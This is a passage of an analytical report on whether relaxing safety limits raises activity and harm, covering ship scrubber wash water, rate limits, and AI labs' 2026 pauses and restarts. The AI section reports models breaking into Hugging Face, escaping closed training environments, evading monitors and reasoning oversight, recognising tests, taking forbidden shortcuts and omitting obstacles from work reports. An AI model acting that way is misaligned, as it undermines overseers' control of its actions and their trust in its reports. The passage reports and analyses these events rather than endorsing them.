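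She also argues that scrubbers add pollution that would not otherwise exist. She says the copper, zinc, chromium and nickel in wash water seem to come from lubricants, systems that stop marine growth, and the ship's pipes, which the acidic water corrodes. Stathatou and colleagues attribute the highest metal readings on their ship mainly to the fuel. In either case, a ship that switched to gas oil would release less metal, because gas oil contains little metal and produces no acidic wash water.

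Estimates of the volume of washwater discharged depend on the assumed flow. One calculation, based on pre-pandemic traffic and the scrubbers installed by the end of 2020, gives about 10 billion cubic metres a year from open-loop systems worldwide. Studies of these systems have found an average flow of about 90 cubic metres per megawatt-hour. The *Hedwig Oldendorff* discharged 48 to 73 cubic metres per megawatt-hour while under way, so a fleet of similar ships would produce considerably less.

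The two sides also measure the pollutants differently. Stathatou and colleagues measured concentrations and found at most 0.31 micrograms of total PAHs per litre of wash water, about a hundredth of what the IMO allowed at that engine setting. Metals were well below strict American and European limits for industrial waste water. But a scrubber like theirs discharges about 10 million litres a day, so even a low concentration can add up to a large amount.

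Hassellöv compares total amounts instead. In 2018, 99 of the more than 8,000 ships that sailed the Baltic used scrubbers. Those 99 released 10 to 100 times as much metal and PAH as all the ships released in sewage, sink and laundry water, and oily engine-room water.

### How toxic the wash water is

Tests show that scrubber wash water can kill small sea creatures. In *Severe Toxic Effects on Pelagic Copepods from Maritime Exhaust Gas Scrubber Effluents*, Thor, Granberg and colleagues (2021) exposed a common North Sea copepod, a tiny crustacean that many fish eat, to wash water from three ships. Even at the weakest doses tested, more animals died and the survivors had trouble moulting, so the experiment did not find a safe level. These doses were 1 per cent wash water from an open-loop system and 0.04 and 0.1 per cent from two closed-loop systems.

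Stathatou and colleagues reply that a moving ship's wash dilutes scrubber water by tens or hundreds of thousands of times within minutes, whereas laboratory animals spend hours or days in it. They cite a 2024 study in which most of the harmful effects disappeared after dilution by 100,000. The effects on sea urchin larvae were the exception and would have needed dilution by more than a million. They therefore think harm is unlikely in the open sea but accept that pollutants could build up in ports and other confined waters.

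That distinction seems right for immediate poisoning, but it is less reassuring about substances that last, because dilution spreads metal without removing it. Hassellöv also warns against relying on yearly averages. In late summer, a warm surface layer in coastal waters can keep the discharge from mixing downwards, exposing animals there to concentrations above the yearly average.

The researchers who tracked the 3,818 ships also put a price on this harm in the Baltic. They scored nine metals and ten PAHs for toxicity and combined the scores with a survey of what people would pay to protect the sea. They estimated the damage at about €0.21 per cubic metre of open-loop scrubber water (plus or minus a third), and at more than €680 million in total by the end of 2022. Over roughly the same period, shipowners saved more than €1.7 billion by not buying gas oil for use there. That is about €70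 of damage and €180 of savings for each tonne of heavy fuel oil.

Those figures alone suggest that the exemption was worth more to shipowners than the value of the damage from marine toxicity. But the savings estimate excludes the cost of the scrubbers, and the damage estimate excludes acidification, excess nutrients, the extra particles in the air and any toxic substance not among the nineteen. Survey answers about the value of a cleaner sea are also a weak basis for a precise figure. As with the quarry, the people who gain are not the people who bear the damage.

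### The dispute over the whole life of the fuel

Stathatou and colleagues also compared the emissions from extracting, refining and transporting each fuel, making the scrubber and running the engine. Heavy fuel oil needs less refining, and with a scrubber it produced 5 per cent less greenhouse gas than gas oil and 8 per cent less than very-low-sulphur oil. It scored about three times worse on marine toxicity and about six times worse on the nutrients that feed algae. The researchers distrusted both marine results because the scoring method treats discharge from a moving ship as if it came from a fixed pipe. They concluded that, with better control of particles, a scrubber was as good as gas oil for large bulk carriers in open seas.

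The study's co-authors include staff of Oldendorff Carriers, the shipping company whose vessel they tested. Hassellöv and five colleagues criticized the study in a July 2026 letter, *Correspondence on “Marine Scrubbers vs Low-Sulfur Fuels”* (Kanchiralla, Lunde Hermansson and colleagues, 2026). They objected that it set aside the marine results, where scrubbers did worst, while accepting other results that were also uncertain. Stathatou, Petrunia and colleagues (2026) replied in *Rebuttal to Correspondence on “Marine Scrubbers vs Low-Sulfur Fuels”*. They denied dismissing the marine results but acknowledged that the scrubber had not outperformed the other fuels on them. They still held that it did as well or better on seven of ten measures, but that count gives a small difference on one measure the same weight as a sixfold difference on another.

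The critics were clearly wrong to calculate that the study's own figures implied €1.1 billion of toxic damage in the Baltic in 2018, rather than the €32 million estimated earlier. The reply points out that they read kilograms as grams and used a number that applied only after dilution. The corrected toxicity per cubic metre is less than a third of the earlier estimate.

Their argument about energy is stronger. Pumping the water takes 80 to 100 kilowatts, which they estimate is about 2 per cent of the ship's energy use. Stathatou and colleagues reply that their measurements of fuel use already included this power. That is correct, but Stathatou and colleagues then divided the emissions by all the energy supplied to the engines, including the part that ran the scrubber. If a ship needs 102 units of energy for a voyage instead of 100, it emits 2 per cent more per voyage even though its emissions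 per unit of energy stay the same.

The two groups also disagree about refining. The critics' figures reduce heavy fuel oil's greenhouse gas advantage over gas oil from 5 per cent to little more than 1 per cent, and the power needed to run the scrubber would cancel that. Stathatou and colleagues defend their data as the closest available match for gas oil. The difference is small by either estimate and gives little reason to favour or oppose scrubbers. A larger climate concern is that scrubbers make it cheaper to stay with oil for another 20 years, though neither analysis measures that effect.

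### Bans on discharging the water

Governments have started to regulate the wash water directly, beginning in harbours, where even Stathatou and colleagues see a risk. In June 2025 OSPAR, the treaty organisation that protects the North-East Atlantic, adopted a binding decision (Tractatenblad, *Verdrag inzake de bescherming van het mariene milieu in het noordoostelijk deel*, 2026). Member countries must ban open-loop discharges in ports and internal waters by 1 July 2027 and all scrubber discharges there by 1 July 2029. A country can delay by up to three years if it explains why. OSPAR will consider by 2027 whether to extend the ban to territorial seas, which reach 12 nautical miles from the coast.

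Spain will ban discharges from every type of scrubber from July 2027, including in its Mediterranean ports, according to PortNews' *Spain to ban all ship scrubber washwater discharges in ports* (2026). Owners can keep their scrubbers but must switch to low-sulphur fuel or hold the wash water for disposal ashore. A ship with an open-loop scrubber produces no wash water when it switches fuel, so this kind of ban reduces the total discharge rather than just moving it out to sea.

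Greenland's parliament has approved a scrubber ban that also covers territorial seas. PortNews' *Clean Shipping Alliance challenges Greenland's 2027 scrubber ban over risk evidence* reports that the alliance, whose members operate more than 3,000 vessels, has challenged the evidence for the ban. The alliance wants a separate risk assessment for each location and type of scrubber, under IMO guidelines from 2022. OSPAR cites the same guidelines in support of its bans, because they advise governments to consider restrictions where waters already fail environmental targets. The two sides disagree largely about whether a government must show harm from scrubbers in its own waters before imposing a ban.

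Shipowners have also argued that they invested in good faith in equipment the IMO had approved. That is a fair objection to a sudden ban, but a scrubber installed in 2020 will have had seven years to pay for itself by the first OSPAR deadline. Port bans also cost some owners very little. Ship & Bunker's *Does Northwest Europe's Discharge Ban Change the Scrubber Equation?* explains that a crude tanker that crosses oceans burns little of its fuel in restricted waters, while a small tanker that calls often at northern European ports loses much more of the saving from its scrubber.

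The IMO has been reviewing discharge rules since 2019 but had not agreed on any global limits by the time OSPAR acted. Belgium, Germany, Greece, Italy and other EU countries pressed for action at a sub-committee meeting in February 2026, according to Ship & Bunker's *Scrubber Discharge and Polar Fuels in Focus at IMO Meeting*. They counted more than 45 countries with some form of restriction, but conceded that experts disagree about the scale of the harm, partly because their research methods differ. Morgan (2026), in *PPR 13*, reported that the meeting produced no sweeping new rules and that the industry still wanted one global standard instead of regional bans.

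In spring 2026 the IMO tightened the air rules again by adopting an emission control area that stretches from Greenland to Portugal and up to 200 nautical miles offshore, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Adopts World’s Largest Emission Control Area and Other Issues at MPEC* (2026). From September 2028, ships there will need fuel with no more than 0.1 per cent sulphur. For most owners the alternative to a scrubber will then be gas oil, which at 2023 prices would at least double what a scrubber saves on each tonne of fuel. OSPAR's ban covers only ports and internal waters, so unless governments extend it, the stricter air limit could lead ships to discharge more wash water across most of the new area.

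## AI: training and releases that resumed after new safeguards

Companies that develop AI mostly decide for themselves when a new safeguard is good enough to resume training or start selling a model, whereas shipowners needed an international body to accept scrubbers before they could keep burning high-sulphur oil. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, twice paused and resumed training of its most advanced models. It also released several models that it rated as capable of breaking into well-protected computers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, stopped some of its own work, and a government order forced it to withdraw its newest model for 19 days.

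The risky activities are training and testing models inside the companies and customers' use of those models. The main harm in these cases is a break-in to someone else's computers, either because a customer misuses a model or because the model exceeds its instructions. The safety measures, which developers call safeguards, include cutting training computers off from the internet, training models to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring tasks and stopping suspicious ones.

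### Rules that developers write for themselves

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One shared feature it describes is a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

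OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) adds that the rules call for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

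An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision, with no outside approval required. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic had gone further and promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's safeguards. It weakened that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change and OpenAI's clause about rivals both loosen a limit because of competition, not because a safeguard has worked, so any extra activity they allow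 adds to total harm but isn't rebound.

Governments have played a smaller part. California and the European Union now have rules on how developers manage serious risks, and OpenAI has published a separate document showing how it meets them. A British government institute tests some models. The American government has directly stopped and restarted the sale of one model, made by Anthropic.

### OpenAI's first pause

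Both of OpenAI's pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. The tasks can involve running code and using other software, so a model can do damage during training, long before its release. The table lists the restarts and the two main releases.

| Date in 2026 | What restarted or went on sale | Safeguards OpenAI cited | Who checked them | What followed |
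|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 18 August | Training of models meant for release | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | OpenAI | Smaller training runs and tests |
| 28 August | The largest reinforcement-learning run | Stricter rules for the training environment | OpenAI | Training until the pause of 20 September |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Refusals, misuse filters, monitoring, restricted cyber functions | OpenAI, with some outside tests | Sales to paying users and software developers |
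| 1 October | Training and internal use of the most advanced models | No internet access, repaired isolation, better monitoring | OpenAI | Training without the internet |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Stricter cyber limits, monitoring | OpenAI | Sales to paying users, with Astra 20 per cent cheaper for developers |

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a browser. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It then stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, and later resumed this work piece by piece under tighter controls.

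On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was still developing, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed work on it, as the framework required, and voluntarily informed the White House.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. The largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller runs, other research and product work continued.

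The new safeguards included stronger barriers between the models and the internet, and a multi-stage monitoring system. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated reviewers. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. Before the break-in, monitoring did not cover every training run that used tools.

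OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored work. A company with a fixed amount of computing power could therefore do about 17 per cent less of this work. To that extent the safeguard reduces activity, although a company can also buy more computers.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August because, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), new safety and security requirements were in place. The company wrote the requirements and judged that the run met them. *Path to Astra* names no outside body that had checked the training environment. The restart resumed a planned run some weeks late rather than adding an extra one.

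### The release of GPT-6 Astra

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. It launched the model two days later, and Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get access over the coming week. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to let more security specialists use them once it was confident that the safeguards blocked misuse without blocking too much defensive work.

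One OpenAI test used jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 41 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a cut of 79 per cent. If real misuse resembled the test, people would need nearly five times as many attempts to succeed as often as before.

Real misuse probably differs from the test, because a person can try again after a refusal. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other filters that look for this behaviour across several conversations, which the model's own refusal rate doesn't include. But Astra is much better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting flaws, so each success could do more damage, and harm per unit of use might not fall even if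 fewer requests get through.

In another test, models given a very hard task could take a forbidden shortcut through the surrounding computer systems. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take the shortcut in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in actual use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, lists outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a specialist testing group. Both groups examined whether the model followed its developers' intentions, and the institute also examined how well people could monitor it. Their results could inform OpenAI's decision, but under the framework they could not block it.

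### A second pause and an 11-day repair

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. According to the company's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it had already replaced live internet access with a stored copy of web pages, but the model found a way out of this closed environment.

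OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of agents, run by its most capable cyber models, try to break out of their isolated environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company admitting that some of these weaknesses let agents get out and reach the live internet. OpenAI found no route that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them. It fixed the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

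OpenAI again designed the test, supplied the testers and judged the result. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published a separate review they had done earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified those repairs.

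The fact that the September incident followed a restart does not show that it was a rebound. Suppose a company makes 100 training runs a month, each with a 1 per cent chance of leading to an escape, and new safeguards then halve that chance. If the company still makes 100 runs, it has a 39 per cent chance of at least one escape in the next month. If it doubles the number of runs, the chance is 63 per cent, the same as before the safeguards. An escape in that month would be unsurprising either way, so it would be very weak evidence that the company had increased its training.

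Better monitoring also makes a company more likely to notice an escape. OpenAI took a week to learn of the July break-in. It has since reviewed its models' earlier activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Many of those actions may have predated the new safeguards. A graph of known incidents by date of disclosure would rise even if the actual number of incidents were falling.

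OpenAI plans to keep its most advanced training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It has not explained which improvements would be enough. Shortly before the October restart, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are used in aviation and nuclear power to set out the evidence that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI now includes large-scale attack tests in its own safety cases.

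### One model withheld and others released

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised task and how it described its work to users. This is the clearest case of OpenAI judging a model inadequate and giving up a planned release.

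GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model from the same generation, went on sale by late October. It is also Critical in cybersecurity and has the protections OpenAI built for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI offered it to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers, and to outside developers at half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI reported that Terra was more likely than its predecessor to stay within its task and to disclose when something had gone wrong, so the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra may have been less serious in Terra.

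GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, with a lighter model called Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in one internal test the new Astra took control of its target in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened its default cyber limits, accepting that the new models would be less useful than GPT-6 Astra for legitimate security work.

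Both GPT-6.2 models left out obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra when reporting on their work. Poor communication about its work was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have considered the omissions a milder fault, but it was still investigating their cause when it released the models. Both models also resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted their refusals.

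The new Astra is also the first of OpenAI's released models to reach the High level for self-improvement, meaning it could contribute substantially to building better AI systems. Before expanding its own use of the model, OpenAI set up a central system that can monitor the model's tasks and stop them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the next day, describes a safety review before each model moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI acknowledges that these reviews slow its releases.

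### Anthropic's suspension and partial pause

Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. On 12 June 2026 the American government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationalities, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

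The dispute seems to have been about whether people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that nobody had shown it evidence of a jailbreak that worked broadly, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that some American organisations had already regained Mythos 5 under a separate government approval. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

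In this case, unlike in OpenAI's restarts, a government could stop the activity and decide when it resumed. The decision allowed use of the two models to rise from zero, its level during the suspension, but only gave customers back the access they had on 11 June. Some customers may also have switched to other companies' models in the meantime, which would have moved the risk to those models rather than removing it.

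Anthropic also voluntarily stopped some work after its models, like OpenAI's, had got out of closed test environments. It halted external cyber evaluations in July and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its late-August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It later resumed both. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the two companies' models in its own cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

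In mid-August, while OpenAI's largest training run was on hold, Anthropic held that its most capable models needed no pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles. The two companies' models and computer systems differ, so both decisions could have been right. But the disagreement shows how much a developer's judgement matters when the developer also writes the rules.

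### Whether activity grew because of the safeguards

Use of these models very probably grew in the autumn. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra to paying customers, followed it with a much cheaper model, and then cut Astra's price. The size of the increase is harder to establish because OpenAI's August and September announcements give no count of training runs, agents or hours of work. METR's investigation of the July break-in found that about 1,200 agents had taken part in that one evaluation, but one count is not enough to measure growth.

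Revenue is an unreliable substitute because it depends on prices as well as use. OpenAI charges outside developers by the token, a piece of text that the model reads or writes. If revenue from a model stayed the same after a 20 per cent price cut, developers would be using 25 per cent more tokens; after a 50 per cent cut, twice as many. Token counts are also imperfect, because customers could finish more tasks without using more tokens if, as OpenAI claims, the GPT-6.2 models get better results with less output. The number of users could stay the same while use grew, since one customer can run many agents.

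Lower prices can increase use even when safeguards stay the same, just as more efficient engines can increase driving. According to OpenAI, Terra performs as well as GPT-6 Astra on one set of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. A company that uses Terra to enter invoices into accounting software may run it all day because it is cheap. Terra also reuses Astra's safeguards. If developing them again would have made Terra too expensive or too late, the safeguards also contributed to any growth in use, but no published data separate the two effects.

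The comparison also depends on whether OpenAI would have released Astra without the safeguards. If it would have followed its framework and withheld Astra, the safeguards made all of Astra's sales possible. Not all of Astra's use is new activity, though, because many customers would otherwise have done the same work with GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI would have released Astra anyway, under pressure from rivals, the safeguards caused little extra use and most of their benefit remains. This second possibility is hard to dismiss because of the framework's clause about competitors.

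Growth that would have happened anyway does not count towards rebound, as with the quarry during a building boom. To separate it from growth that a release caused, researchers would need a similar group of customers who did not get the new model, but OpenAI's main releases went to paying customers around the world within days.

The restrictions on cyber functions offer a better opportunity to measure how much extra work a permission produces. OpenAI let testers use the functions first and planned to admit other security specialists later, so a study could compare the two groups before and after the second gained access. The study would also need a record of accidents and misuse in each group. The early testers may have been unusually careful or skilled, which could bias the comparison.

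Training is a clearer case in one respect, because OpenAI had planned the largest run before pausing it. The delay and the cost of monitoring reduced training in the short term. If the new safeguards later lead the company to run more agents or restore their access to the live internet, activity or harm per run could grow beyond what the old system would have allowed. Neither change was visible by mid-November, when training was still offline.

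### Safeguards and commercial pressure

Developers argue that safeguards let people use helpful models at an acceptable risk. Security specialists can use a model with strong cyber capabilities to find flaws before criminals do. OpenAI's tests before the October restart exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression software, and its maintainers released a corrected version. Withholding the models would also leave customers with older ones that were less likely to respect limits in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also claims, based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face break-in, that the safeguards on its products would have prevented it. The break-in happened in a research setting without those safeguards.

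That last argument is also a reason for caution, because strong protection in one setting did not carry over to another. The benefit to security specialists also depends on flaws being repaired before someone exploits them. The underlying fault in Brotli was corrected in the source code in February, but nobody knew then that it was a security problem, and users had no new version until after OpenAI reported it.

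Critics believe competition decides when a pause ends. During the August pause, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Shipper, the head of a technology company, told Axios that researchers inside the AI companies were seriously concerned because the problem had turned out to be more widespread than they first thought.

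In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi credits OpenAI with openly reporting its models' faults but doubts that its precautions would be enough when they mattered most. He cites OpenAI's finding that the new Astra sometimes evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did and shows more signs of recognising tests. If both trends continue, a safeguard could still pass its checks while protecting people less, and harm per unit of activity would then rise.

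Timing alone is weak evidence of commercial pressure, because a company that releases models every few weeks will often do so near a rival's important date. OpenAI also accepted a delay to Astra, the loss of GPT-6.1 Astra and engineering work that it said came at "great cost" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), all of which are hard to explain if safety had no influence on the schedule. Commercial pressure could still affect how much evidence managers demand before they restart. An 11-day pause could reflect either a quick, thorough repair or a standard set low enough to meet quickly, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the standard and checking the repairs.

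## What decided whether activity grew and harm returned

The AI developers resumed work under much the same bargain as in the other six cases, but the outcomes differed greatly. The table's two columns on change compare what happened with what would probably have happened under the old limit, as far as anyone can tell.

| Case | Safety measure | Who verified it | Relaxation | Was the old limit binding? | Change in activity | Change in total harm | Strength of evidence |
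|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii swordfish | Circle hooks, fish bait | Federal agency, with an observer on every trip | End of the yearly limit on sets | No, for the fleet as a whole | Up 6.5 per cent at most, then down | Almost none from the relaxation | Strong for Hawaiian boats, weak for foreign ones |
| North Sea cod | Selective nets, closures, cameras | National officials | Extra days at sea, extra quota | Only for some fleets | Unknown | Unknown | Fair for single boats, weak for the stock |
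| Learner drivers | Approved course | Driving schools | Solo driving three or four months sooner | Yes, for many learners | Up to four more months of solo driving each | Probably up, amount unknown | Fair |
| Mexico City | Cleaner cars | Licensed test centres | End of the weekly ban for older cars that passed | Probably | Up by a few per cent at most | Unknown | Weak |
| Air traffic | Accurate height-keeping | National authorities, regional monitors | Half the vertical gap | Yes for cruising levels, unknown for flights | Unknown | Up somewhat, amount unknown | Strong on equipment, weak on growth |
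| Ship fuel | Scrubbers | Officials, using exhaust readings | Continued use of high-sulphur oil | Yes, for the choice of fuel | High-sulphur oil well up, shipping probably little changed | More pollution in the sea, overall effect unknown | Strong on fuel, disputed on harm |
| AI | Isolation, monitoring, refusals | Mostly the developers | Restarted training, new releases | Yes for paused training, unknown for releases | Use very probably up, amount unknown | Unknown | Weak |

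Hawaii is the only case with enough data to calculate a rebound, which was less than 1 per cent for loggerheads. In the other cases, even the activity figures are often rough.

High-sulphur ship fuel has regained market share since 2020 as more ships fit scrubbers, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Argus Media reports that Dutch sales of this fuel reached 2.2 million tonnes in 2025, the highest since 2019, while total ship fuel sales there were the lowest since records began in 2015. This fits the view that scrubbers changed what ships burned much more than how far they sailed, although some ships may have refuelled in other countries. The direction is clear, but the amounts are less certain, because S&P Global puts high-sulphur sales at Rotterdam alone at 2.6 million tonnes in the first nine months of 2025, more than Argus Media gives for the whole country in the whole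 year.

Official figures for Mexico City also disagree. City authorities put the number of extra vehicles at one million, according to *Mexico eyes stricter car emissions amid smog alert* (2016), while the federal figure was 1.4 million. If the lower figure is right, the exemption added roughly 4 per cent, rather than 5 or 6, to the number of cars allowed out each day.

### Whether the old limit was binding

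Loosening a limit that nobody has reached changes very little. Hawaii's swordfish fleet was using 83 per cent of its permitted sets when the limit ended. According to the Federal Register notice (2009), the change would allow more fishing, but the number of boats fell from 35 in 2006 to 11 in 2018 (Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council, 2020). Some European cod fleets also had not used all their permitted days. By contrast, without scrubbers the sulphur limit would have kept nearly every ship off high-sulphur oil, and owners kept fitting scrubbers even as the saving on fuel shrank. S&P Global reports that the premium for low-sulphur fuel fell from $120.90 a tonne in 2023 to $65.60 in the first 11 months of 2025. Over the same period, the number of ships with scrubbers rose from 5,469 to an expected 6,712. An authority can often check in advance whether a limit is holding activity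 back by comparing it with actual use, though a fleet average may hide a few boats whose owners want to fish more. For the learner drivers and Mexico City, the evidence that the limit held people back comes partly from how eagerly they took up the permission, so using the limit to explain that eagerness would be circular.

### Limits on harm per unit and caps on the total

Most of the seven cases involve a limit on harm per unit, such as sulphur per tonne of fuel, fatal accidents per flight hour or exhaust per car. Economists call this a rate limit. It does not cap the number of tonnes, hours or cars, and some rate limits reward extra output.

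In *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?*, Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) worked out how that happens. A low-carbon fuel standard, which California was then preparing, limits the average emissions per unit of energy in the fuel a company sells. Suppose the company sells *q*₁ units of petrol, each emitting *b*₁, and *q*₂ units of ethanol, each emitting a smaller amount *b*₂. If the standard is *r*, the company must satisfy

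(*b*₁*q*₁ + *b*₂*q*₂) / (*q*₁ + *q*₂) ≤ *r*.

It can comply by selling less petrol or more ethanol, and it usually earns most by doing some of both. In a competitive market, it will sell each fuel up to the point where

price = marginal cost + *v*(*b* − *r*),

where *v* is the profit that one more kilogram of permitted emissions would bring. For petrol, which is dirtier than the standard, the last term is positive and works like a tax. For ethanol it is negative and works like a subsidy, because each extra unit of ethanol pulls down the average and makes room for more petrol. But ethanol causes emissions too. An efficient policy would tax it lightly, and the standard subsidises it instead.

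Say petrol emits 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide per unit of energy, ethanol emits 6, and the standard is 9.

- Before: 100 × 10 + 20 × 6 = 1,120 kg, or 9.3 kg per unit.
- After: 96 × 10 + 32 × 6 = 1,152 kg, or 9 kg per unit.

The company has met the standard, but its emissions have risen by about 3 per cent because it now sells 128 units of energy instead of 120. It could also have complied by cutting petrol to 60 units and leaving ethanol at 20, which would have reduced emissions to 720 kg. Holland and colleagues show that a rise is more likely if the supply and demand for ethanol respond much more strongly to price than those for petrol, or if the standard is loose. If total emissions were instead capped at 1,120 kg, a company that sold 32 units of ethanol could sell at most 92.8 units of petrol. It could still sell more energy than before, but its emissions could not rise.

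Emissions could rise, but Holland and colleagues found this unlikely when they simulated an American standard with a range of plausible values. In one version, a 10 per cent cut in average carbon content reduced emissions by 45 per cent. Their main objection was the cost, which they put at $307 to $2,272 for each tonne avoided. They compared this with a rule that divides a company's emissions by its past output. Selling more ethanol doesn't improve that ratio, so the rule works as a cap, and it could achieve the same reduction for $60 to $868 a tonne. In the example, dividing by the 120 units sold previously and keeping the standard at 9 would cap emissions at 1,080 kg.

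Holland and colleagues apply their result to any policy that limits a rate when the aim is to control a total. They cite South African school-leaving exams, where the pass rate rose after 1997 but the number of passes fell slightly. A rate can improve while the total gets worse, but the hidden subsidy arises only where clean units can offset dirty ones in an average. The EU's exemption for boats with little cod in their catch worked that way, since a crew could dilute its cod with other fish. The limits on cars, ships and air traffic allow growth without rewarding it. Each car or ship has to pass by itself, so adding a clean one does not allow anyone to run a dirtier one. In air traffic, extra flights on the same routes raise the risk per hour, which makes the target harder to meet.

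Only Hawaii's fishery had a hard cap on total harm, though the Scottish camera boats came close, because every cod they caught counted against a quota. A cap doesn't rise with demand, so a busy year can become very expensive. Holland and colleagues recall that California's electricity crisis almost destroyed a regional market in pollution permits, after people argued that its rigid limits had helped to push up power prices. A rate limit lets emissions rise in such a year, which is part of its political appeal.

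A fleet can also overshoot its cap. NOAA Fisheries lists 17 loggerheads caught in 2019, equal to the cap, but the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council later counted 20. The council also complained that a rising capture rate prompts no response until the fleet reaches the cap. Even so, an overshoot of three turtles is small compared with the number that unlimited fishing could have caught at that year's capture rate.

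### What the check measured, who else was harmed and how fast the rule could change

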